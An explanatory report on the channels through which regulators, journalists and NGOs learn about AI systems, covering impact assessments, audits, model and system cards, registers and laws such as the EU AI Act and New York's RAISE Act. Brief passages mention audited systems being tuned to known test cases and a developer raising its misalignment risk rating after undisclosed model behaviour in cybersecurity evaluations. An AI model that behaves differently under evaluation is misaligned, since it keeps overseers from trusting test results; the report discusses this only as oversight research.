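# How regulators, journalists and NGOs get information about AI systems

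## What outsiders want to know, and what separates one channel from another

Organisations use AI systems to score job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants, and a few companies build the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Most information about these systems is held by the companies that build them or the organisations that run them. Regulators, journalists, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and researchers get it through several channels: impact assessments, published documentation, audits, query access, decision logs, incident reports and legal demands for records. A channel is any way information about an AI system reaches someone outside the organisation that builds or runs it.

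Suppose a benefits office uses a system that scores each claimant for the likelihood of an overpayment, and staff investigate the people with the highest scores. One woman in a poor district has to hand over a year of bank statements, and a journalist asks whether the system picked her out because of where she lives. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a page about the EU's main AI law, explains that often nobody can find out why a system produced a particular output, so it may be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. Its two examples are hiring decisions and public benefits.

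### Four kinds of information

An outsider can start with the woman's own file, which records a single decision: the data that went into the system about her, the score that came out and what the official did next. The file might show that her address was among the inputs, or that the office had her income wrong, but it cannot show how the system treats people like her who live elsewhere. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023), a survey of how governments discover algorithmic harms, notes that individuals often cannot tell that a system has treated them unfairly, though groups sometimes can. It gives the example of a number of YouTube creators who pooled their cases and documented that videos with LGBTQ-related words in the title appeared to lose their advertising income.

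Aggregate metrics do that pooling for everyone. In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 claimants live in the woman's district. The system flags 200 people there (10 percent) and 400 of the other 8,000 (5 percent). Investigators find a real overpayment in 60 of the 200 cases and 120 of the 400, which is 30 percent in both places. The office can report that a flag is right equally often wherever the claimant lives. A critic can report that 7 percent of the district's claimants went through an investigation that found nothing, against 3.5 percent elsewhere. Both reports are correct, but neither shows whether the address made the difference, since incomes and family sizes may also vary between districts.

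Statements of purpose and limitations cover what the system is for, what data it learned from, who the developer tested it on and where it is known to fail. If the scoring system learned from past investigations, and past investigators spent most of their time in the woman's district, the journalist has a possible explanation for the gap. Such design choices can be very hard to infer from outside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) recounts that around 2017 one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave "reactions" five times as much weight as "likes". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021.

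The last kind of information is the trained model itself, which turns inputs into scores. With access to it, the journalist could submit the woman's data twice, changing only the address, and compare the results. No other kind of information allows so direct a test because, as Cen and Alur explain, the same training data or training procedure can produce many models that behave differently. Only the finished model shows how the system in use will act. But the journalist could not learn from the model why its developers made their choices, or what the official does with the score.

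A channel can carry several of these kinds at once, which is one reason people mix the channels up. For example, Cen and Alur's table of laws that require audits includes Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that the responsible department fills in about its own system. An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect and how, written by or for the organisation responsible for it. An audit checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a finding. People mix up other channels too. A model card or system card is the developer's document about one model or system, while a register is a public list of systems in use, with a standard entry for each. A decision log grows case by case whether or not anything goes wrong, while someone writes an incident report after an event in which a system caused harm or broke its limits. Query access,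 often through an application programming interface (API) that lets a program put questions to the system, becomes an audit only when somebody uses it to test the system against criteria.

### Who is asking, and with what powers

Two organisations are usually involved in producing a score. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds the system, and the deployer, here the benefits office, uses it in its own work. The developer tends to have the training data and test results, while the deployer tends to have the case files. Sometimes one organisation is both developer and deployer.

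In principle, regulators can compel either of them to answer. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can examine algorithms by issuing a civil investigative demand, a compulsory order for information. Brookings also cites the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which audited the hotel rankings on the booking site Trivago and found that they misled consumers. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) empowers the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, to order companies within its remit to open their systems, explain them and retain relevant data and documents. Public bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights may request documentation that exists under the AI Act through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, which must obtain it from the developer or deployer if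 necessary.

Many regulators have much less. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US telecommunications and information agency, quotes a list of what many federal agencies lack: the authority to make companies keep data, code, models and documentation, to subpoena that material, and to set rules for its use, as well as the technical ability to audit it. Powers over general-purpose models are also limited. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, a group that excludes the United States and China. It found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law and that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings.

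Journalists, NGOs and independent researchers have no legal powers of inspection, except that the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers get data from large platforms under its terms. They can test a product that is open to customers, but not an internal system such as a fraud score in a benefits office. They can request government documents under freedom-of-information laws, which helps somewhat with a benefits office but usually not with a private employer. NGOs can also go to court. Insiders sometimes disclose material, as Frances Haugen did when she gave regulators and journalists thousands of pages of internal Facebook documents that contradicted the company's public statements.

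The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the woman a right that the journalist lacks. It entitles individuals to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them, though Brookings describes home insurers' answers to such requests as limited.

### Five questions to ask of any channel

Channels differ in who starts them, who controls the content, when they deliver, whether anyone can check the content, and who may see it.

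Which systems come to light depends largely on who starts the process. A channel started by the developer or deployer can reveal systems that no outsider has heard of, but it depends on that organisation's diligence and candour. A journalist who files a request does not depend on either, but must already suspect that the system exists. Some laws let both developers and outsiders start the process. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) requires a state office to set up a mechanism through which a developer or any member of the public can report a critical safety incident.

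An organization that controls what it discloses can mislead without lying. The benefits office in the example could publish the 30 percent and leave out the 7 and the 3.5. Brookings warns that loosely worded disclosure rules let companies cherry-pick statistics in this way. Developers may also have a right to withhold information. According to the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), they may redact their transparency reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they justify the redactions and keep records.

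Information can reach outsiders before a system launches or years after it has done harm. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete and release an impact assessment before a system goes into production. New York City bars employers from using a hiring tool unless it has undergone a bias audit within the past year. Under the RAISE Act, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). News of the Facebook weighting took about four years to reach the public. Outsiders generally want both early and late information, because early information is largely forecast and late information doesn't help the people the system has already harmed.

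Channels also differ in whether they let outsiders check a claim. If the benefits office states that its system ignores location, an outsider with query access can test the claim in an afternoon. Without that access, the outsider has to take the office's word. Brookings argues that audits appeal to regulators because they do not require trust in the developer's claims, but this is true only of audits that examine the system, and some only review documents. Even testing the system can give misleading results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

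Disclosures to a wider audience tend to include less detail. Brookings distinguishes disclosure to the affected individual, to the public and to another organisation such as a regulator, and notes that the last can include proprietary details because it stays private. One statute may use more than one of these. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), another part of the RAISE Act, large developers must publish their safety frameworks on their websites and send the state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The regulator can therefore use both, while journalists have only what is published on the websites.

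### Levels of access to the model

Access to "the model itself" comes in degrees, for which Casper and colleagues borrow three terms from software testing and add a fourth.

Black-box access lets an outsider only submit inputs of their choice and study the outputs. Anyone who types a question into ChatGPT has it. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities the model computes before it produces an answer. White-box access lets the outsider examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. A model card gives a limited form of this access.

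The fourth kind of access is separate from white-box access. Someone may have every weight of the benefits model but know nothing of the memo that explains why address became an input, or have the memo but be unable to run a single query. Authors also define white-box access differently. Cen and Alur include the training procedure and source code, which Casper and colleagues would put outside the box, so an audit report that mentions "white-box access" needs to list what the auditors had. Authors also disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for rigorous work.

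### The laws that recur, as of December 2026

Of the six legal instruments that come up repeatedly, the EU AI Act has the dates that cause the most trouble. Its heaviest duties, including logging and technical documentation, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include CV-sorting software, credit scoring, certain systems that control access to public services, and AI safety components in products. These duties have been delayed, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026.

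The EU therefore postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Most of the rest of the Act already applies, including the chapter on general-purpose models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the statute text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). This date is also easy to get wrong, because the law's registration portal opened in November 2026 and some news coverage treated the law as already in effect. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier set for "large frontier developers". Wiley notes that the thresholds for computing power and revenue match those of California's SB 53, which, according to Schwab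 and colleagues, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Law | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers of AI systems, according to risk; developers of general-purpose models | Bans apply since February 2025 and general-purpose model duties since August 2025; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
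| EU Digital Services Act | Online intermediaries; yearly independent audits for very large platforms and search engines | Applies in full since February 2024 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | About 97 federal institutions that automate administrative decisions, fully or partly | Applies to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones after significant modification |
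| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools for hiring or promotion | In effect since 2023 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models); more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with the same thresholds as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open |

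Little in the table helps the woman with the bank statements. The two American state laws cover developers of frontier models, the city law covers employment, and the Digital Services Act covers online services. Canada's directive would fit her case well if a federal department ran the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when the system only supplies a score and an officer makes the final decision. But the directive excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's main child benefit.

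In the EU, a journalist investigating a high-risk AI system may have a long wait for information under the AI Act. Systems already in use when the Act's high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Until the duties apply, the journalist has to rely mostly on older instruments, above all public-records requests, the affected person's rights under data-protection law, and the courts.

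## Impact assessments before and after a system is put to use

An impact assessment published before a system has scored anyone can only be a forecast. For example, a benefits office can predict that its scoring system will send investigators to some districts more often than others, and it can explain how it would detect this. It cannot yet report how many of those investigations found nothing in each district, because none has taken place.

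After launch, evaluators can count the flags, fruitless investigations, complaints and overturned decisions, and compare them with the forecast. People call both the forecast and the later evaluation algorithmic impact assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, an article that draws on a trial in British healthcare, describes these assessments as covering a system's effects on society before and throughout its use. To find out which kind a document is, a journalist can look for figures from live cases, which a forecast does not have.

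The GDPR requires organisations to produce a separate document, the data protection impact assessment, when their use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This requirement applies whether or not they use AI to process the data. The assessment covers what personal data the organisation collects, why it needs the data and what could go wrong for the people concerned. The GDPR does not require organisations to publish these assessments.

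The office's written plan to check for differences between districts is part of an impact assessment, while running the check and reporting that the system failed a stated limit is an audit. Officials find the boundaries difficult too. After the Dutch government tried out its own fundamental rights assessment on real projects, its *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommended clarifying how the assessment relates to other impact assessments, risk assessments, compliance assessments and conformity assessments.

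### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any new system that makes or supports an administrative decision. Canada publishes both the questionnaire and the scoring rules, so outsiders can see what follows from a department's answers. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risk.

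The risk questions fall into six areas. Staff explain why they want to automate, who built the system, whether the algorithm can generate explanations of its outputs and how it uses protected characteristics. They identify the decision it supports, then rate the possible effects on people's rights, health, finances and dignity, and how long those effects would last. They also describe the data, including whether the system uses personal information. The questions on data and impact account for 107 of the 169 available points.

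The mitigation questions cover whom the department consulted and what it has done about data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, such as keeping audit trails and giving people a way to contest a decision. The department can score up to 77 points on these questions.

Suppose a federal department ran the benefits system. The last column below is invented, while the other figures are the current Canadian ones.

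| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 34 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 54 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **60** |

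A department can deduct 15 percent from its raw score only if it earns at least 80 percent of the maximum mitigation points, which takes 62 points. The benefits system has 60 points, or 78 percent, so its score stays at 95. That is 56 percent of 169, which puts the system in level III, "high impact".

Now suppose the department gains two more mitigation points, for a total of 62. The deduction then applies, and the score falls to 80.75, or 48 percent of the maximum. This puts the system in level II, "moderate impact", although its risks haven't changed. Only systems near a boundary can move this way. A level III system can drop to level II if its raw score is below about 59 percent of the maximum.

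Missing knowledge can have the same effect. Under the instructions, staff who do not know an answer should choose the lowest-scoring option. On a mitigation question this loses the department points, but on a risk question it makes the system look safer. If staff could not answer risk questions that accounted for 11 of the 95 points, the raw score would be 84, just under 50 percent, and the system would be in level II without any deduction.

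### What the level decides

The level determines which safeguards the department owes.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of the decision | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | System may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | System may decide alone | No special approval |
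| III | 51–75% | High; can be hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board (a cabinet committee) |

The peer-review column follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The two columns to its right follow the 2023 text of Canada's directive, which the government amended in June 2025. Human involvement still increases with the level under the current rules.

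The level also affects what the woman with the bank statements would learn. Under the 2023 text, a department could use a level I system without notifying the people it assessed. From level II upwards, the department had to post a plain-language notice wherever it offered the service, and at levels III and IV it also had to publish documentation about the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which preceded the amendments, proposed extending notice to every level. It also proposed dropping the duty to release the government's own source code, on the grounds that no other federal code was subject to such a rule.

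A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, so that the level can shape the project. It completes it again just before the system goes live, to check whether the answers still describe what the department built. It must publish this second version in English and French on the government's open-data portal. Only a new assessment can change the level, so carrying out the required safeguards does not lower it.

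After launch, departments review the assessment on a schedule they choose. The tool's instructions suggest more frequent reviews for level III and IV systems and for those that affect many people. Some changes call for a new assessment straight away. The Government of Canada's guide on the directive's scope lists better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients and use for another service. Security patches, routine maintenance and retraining that does not significantly change how the system works do not count.

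Assessments made before the 2025 update to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* use an older scale, with a maximum raw score of 126 and a maximum mitigation score of 46. One assessment from that period, published in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, gives a system for managing benefit claims a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The raw score is 24 percent of the maximum, which put the system in level I, three points below level II. The department therefore did not have to provide a peer review or a notice.

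### The EU and US versions

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems, rather than the developers, to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report coordinated by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists those covered as public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and organisations that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or insurance. A public benefits office would have to write an assessment, but a private employer that uses a high-risk system to sort CVs would not, unless it provides a public service.

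Under the Act's 2024 text, the deployer describes in its assessment how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and what harm they might suffer. It also explains who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The assessment does not produce a score. If a data protection impact assessment already covers some of these points, the new assessment adds to it. The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it when the facts change.

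The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template, but does not need its approval to go ahead. The public sees much less. Public authorities must put a summary of the findings in an EU database, but banks and insurers need not, and police and migration authorities make their entries in a closed section. The starting date is now 2 December 2027, because the high-risk duties were postponed. CECU gives August 2026, which was correct when its researchers finished in June 2025.

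The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the rules for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects and the costs. The assessment must also include the results of an independent review and show that someone has accepted the risk. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, which their chief AI officers can waive in writing.

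| | Canada | EU, Article 27 | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The department that will use the system | The deployer | The agency that will use the system |
| First due | At the start of design, and again before launch | Before first use | Before use |
| What an outside authority receives | The published results | The completed template | Information on waivers; more if the budget office asks |
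| What the public sees | The answers, score and level | A summary, for most public authorities | A yearly list of AI uses and summaries of waivers |

Of the three, only Canada's rules put the assessment itself in front of a journalist.

Most private companies outside the groups in Article 27 have no comparable duty, though some assess their systems voluntarily. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues carried out 107 assessments with staff who build recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems at a large online company. Their paper, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, lists the lack of standardisation across industry among the gaps that threaten the usefulness of such assessments.

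### How many assessments Canada has published

Canadian departments had published only 18 assessments by 2024, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. That looks low given that the directive had applied to new systems for around four years, but the count does not show how many systems needed an assessment. Departments might have ignored the rule, or they might have launched few systems that fell under it. Canada's AI Register, a public list of federal systems, could help to show which explanation is right if its entries showed which systems fall under the directive.

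The immigration department said in the Government of Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a written answer to a parliamentary question, that it had published more assessments than any other department and had received a perfect score for compliance with the directive in a government management review. The Treasury Board Secretariat evidently wanted firmer evidence across government. Its 2024 proposals included a compliance summary for each system, approved by a senior official and submitted before launch, and a yearly public digest of the results.

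### What a published assessment tells the people it concerns

One of the immigration department's assessments covers a system that sorts temporary resident visa applications from people outside Canada by complexity. In some routine cases, the system also decides by itself that the applicant is eligible, but only officers refuse applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment and its peer review with the questions applicants were asking each other online.

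The assessment put the system in level II and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It reported bias testing, audit trails and records of when officers overrode the system, but repeatedly noted that much of this material was not public. It gave few details about which features of an application the system used or how the sorting affected an applicant's wait. The format is part of the reason, since only nine of the 65 risk questions invited a long written answer.

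The peer review, by Canada's National Research Council, was more informative. It identified the model as a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow, and described how the department trained and checked it. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

To get the applicants' side, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums in September 2025. They grouped the posts by topic with software, then closely read the three groups specifically about these visas, about 5 percent of the total. Applicants wanted to know how much money in the bank was enough, whether a US visa would speed things up and whether their nationality mattered. Some were waiting to find out if their parents could come for a birth. The assessment discussed testing for gender bias but had little on nationality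 or wealth, and it did not treat waiting as a harm.

Das and colleagues conclude that the documents serve institutional reporting better than public understanding. Their comparison supports this with respect to content, since the assessment lacks answers to the questions people were asking. It is weaker evidence about whether the assessment would have helped applicants, because nobody showed it to them and Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants. Many of the posts were also about refusals, which come from officers, so even a very candid account of the sorting system would not have explained those decisions.

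### What filling in the form does to the people who fill it in

An assessment is also supposed to make the people writing it notice problems while they can still change the design. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested this with 38 students in a university AI ethics course. In an 80-minute online class, teams of three or four played the staff of a company with a realistic video chatbot. Half of the teams had a general-purpose chatbot, and the other half had one that interviewed job candidates. Each team worked through one of three templates, from Canada, Microsoft or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council.

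The students answered the same questions before and after, and half changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and the responsibility they assigned to machine-learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. The second increase was largest among those who used Canada's template, which had the most detailed section on mitigation.

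The harms the students noticed depended on which ones their template mentioned. Five students listed stereotyping as a new concern, and all five had used the Microsoft template, which includes a question about it. Several who had used the US template raised effects on children, which only that template covered. This suggests that template writers can draw assessors' attention to particular harms, but also that assessors may overlook harms the template omits.

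These results are suggestive at best. The sample was small, Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and no group discussed the product without a template, so the discussion alone might have produced the change. The students also had no real product, budget or deadline. The main limitation is that the study measured opinions and did not test whether a template helps people predict harms that later occur.

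Several students could not work out how Canada's scores followed from their answers. Teams with the general-use chatbot struggled with all three templates because they could not say who would use the product or for what. A developer of frontier models would have the same difficulty filling in a form designed for a single decision.

### Can an organisation assess itself?

In Canada, the EU and the US, the organisation that wants to use the system writes the assessment. In Canada it also has a reason to score the system low, since a higher level brings outside reviewers, a mandatory human decision and more senior approval. That does not prove that departments understate impact, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's AI Register, observes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. The visa assessment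 shows how much discretion departments have. A reader may doubt that a visa system has almost no effect on anyone's rights, but the department's reasoning, that the system only sorts and approves, is not absurd.

Canada's main check on these assessments is peer review. Reviewers must check the responses against the available information and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. They should have access to the model where possible, though they need not reproduce its results. Before the system goes live, the department publishes the review, or a plain-language summary if the full text must be withheld for security, privacy or intellectual-property reasons.

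The peer review requirement has two weaknesses. The first is that the department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work. The government's guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and asks departments to disclose and manage such conflicts, but it still lets them choose the reviewer. The second, more serious weakness is that peer review is required only if the department's own scoring puts the system above level I. A department that wrongly puts its system in level I does not need a peer review, so no reviewer has to check for the scoring error that most needs to be caught.

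Publication partly fills that gap, because level I assessments are public too. A journalist can add up the points, see how close the system came to the next level and ask about any answer that looks too generous. Checking the answers is harder. One student who used Canada's template pointed out that many questions gave credit for having a procedure that the organisation could write itself, without specifying what it should contain. Das and colleagues likewise found that outsiders could not verify many of the visa assessment's claims about fairness and safeguards. The June 2025 update may help a little, because the form now has more detailed questions and more space for explanations, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

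Departments could also consult the people affected, who have no reason to want a low score. Consultations earn only 10 of the questionnaire's 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted no one could still score 67, above the 62 it needs for the deduction. The questions also don't specify whom departments should consult. For the visa system, the department reported consulting academics, the privacy commissioner and immigration lawyers, who would know a good deal about applicants' problems but are not applicants themselves.

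The remaining option is to redo the assessment with real data, which would let outsiders test the forecast. Canada's rules partly require this. Departments must monitor outcomes and update the published assessment, and the 2024 proposals would have required them to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system. But departments only have to publish figures on how effectively and efficiently the system meets the programme's objectives, so the benefits office could still leave out its fruitless investigations.

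## Model cards, technical files and public registers

An impact assessment covers one planned use of a system. Developers and public bodies also keep documents that describe a system for as long as it is in use. The three main kinds are model cards, technical files and public registers, and they differ most in who can read them.

Anyone can read a model card, a system card or an entry in a public register. A technical file gives more detail about how the developer built the model or system, but the developer keeps it for regulators, who must treat it as confidential.

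| | Model or system card | Technical file | Register entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Developer | Developer | Usually the public body that uses the system |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Regulators; business customers see parts of some files | Anyone |
| Main contents | Uses, test results, limitations | Design, training, data | Purpose, users, supplier, status |
| When it appears | Usually at release | Before the model or system goes on the market | Varies; sometimes during development |
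| Can a journalist check it? | Partly, if the product is open to customers | No | Rarely |

The company that developed the benefits system would write the model card and the technical file, and the benefits office would write the register entry. The journalist could read the card and the entry, and might learn from the entry that the system exists.

### What the documents contain

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card in 2019. Their template included sections for the model's details, intended use, training and evaluation data, results broken down by group, ethical considerations and caveats. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) describes the proposal's main example, a card for a classifier that detects smiles in a public collection of celebrity photographs. The card gave the classifier's false positives and false negatives by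 age and gender, so readers could see whether it made more mistakes with some groups. Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the site adopted the card as a text file attached to each model.

The cards for frontier models are now far longer. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 recent cards from nine developers, puts the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, how much it could speed up AI research, how good it is at cyberattacks and how it handles harmful requests. It also mentions testing by METR, an independent evaluator. METR's report has its own section in the card for the next version, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

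Unlike the smile detector, a general-purpose model has no single task whose failure rate can be listed on its card. The card can only include results for the tasks the developer chose to test.

The EU AI Act will require a technical file for every high-risk system once its delayed duties start. Developers of general-purpose models already have to keep documentation. They can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that comes with a form to fill in. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies which of three readers each item is for, and sometimes gives them different levels of precision:

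| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the values set in training) | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computing power used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Included | Included | Included |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | About 300 words | About 300 words | Not included |
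| Reasons for key design choices in training | About 200 words | About 200 words | Not included |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Included | Included | Included |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Not included | Not included | Included |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, developers that sign the Code need only consider making the form public. They do have to publish a summary of the training content and contact details for requests. The AI Office has to request particular items from the form, give a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. Companies that build on the model receive the items meant for them without asking, and normally get an answer to further questions within 14 days. Most free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

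The form includes the energy used in training but has no field for test results or known failures. The Code covers risk documentation for the most advanced models in a separate chapter on safety and security. For any other general-purpose model, a regulator who obtained the whole form would not learn how often the model makes mistakes.

Register entries are shorter than model cards and technical files. Canada's include the system's name, purpose, developer, main users, status, capabilities, data sources and results, and whether it uses the government's banks of personal information.

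### When an accurate card becomes misleading

Suppose the card for the benefits system shows that of 600 people the system flagged, 180, or 30 percent, had been overpaid. A year later the developer retrains the system, and the office lowers the score at which it opens an investigation. The system now flags 1,000 people, of whom 200, or 20 percent, have been overpaid. Investigations that find no overpayment have risen from 420 to 800. The card's figures are still correct for the version the developer tested, but a journalist who quotes 30 percent as the current rate will be wrong.

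The same problem can arise when an unchanged system is put to a new use. If the city's housing office buys it to screen applicants for rent support, the 30 percent figure is not evidence of how well it works there, because the developer never tested it on those applicants.

Frontier models change quickly. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), replaced the model ten weeks later. The new version has its own card, but readers still have to match the card to the version in use.

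A card can also go out of date when the developer learns something new. In the September card, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A customer who relied on the earlier rating would have missed this change even if they were still using the same model.

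Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is open only to vetted organisations. A cyberattack score for Mythos is good evidence of what the model can do, but it overstates what an ordinary Fable customer can get it to do. Anthropic explains the difference on the card's first pages, but the explanation could easily be left out when somebody copies the score into a table.

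In principle, the technical file is the best of these documents for tracking updates. Developers that sign the Code must revise their documentation when the facts change and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office could therefore work out what a developer had recorded about the version in use on a given date. Journalists depend on the developer leaving old model cards online. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that developers rarely revised their public documents after major updates or new safety measures. New uses are harder to track in any of these documents, because the developer may never hear about them.

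Mehta and colleagues raise a related problem with systems made of several models. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 combined models that wrote replies with others that screened them for safety, and it used feedback from users. A separate card for each classifier would not explain the chatbot's behaviour, because each part's performance depended on the others. System cards partly solve this because they also cover the safeguards around a model, but they describe only the combination that the developer sells, not any data or rules that the benefits office might add.

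### How complete the documents are

The best-known measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked.

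The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and how that use affects them or others. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high test score reflects a model's ability or questions it had already seen in training.

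The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website, explains that the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two at the bottom. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37.

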